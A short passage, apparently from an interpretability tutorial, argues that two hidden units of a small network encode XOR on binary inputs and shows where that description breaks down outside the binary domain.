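We should also check that the pair doesn't merely store a and b for a later unit to compare. It doesn't, because h1 and h2 are both 0 whether a and b are both 0 or both 1. The evidence therefore permits this conclusion:

When a, b and c are 0 or 1, h1 and h2 together encode a XOR b. The output unit adds h1 and h2 with equal weights and combines the sum with h3's copy of c, as an AND gate would. This remains true when someone sets h1 and h2 to any pair of values they take together on these inputs.

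"{h1, h2} is an XOR gate" is a reasonable short version if the domain is stated with it. Outside that domain, for example when a is 2 and both b and c are 0, h1 is 2 and the network outputs ReLU(2 + 0 + 0 − 1) = 1, whereas an AND with c would output 0.
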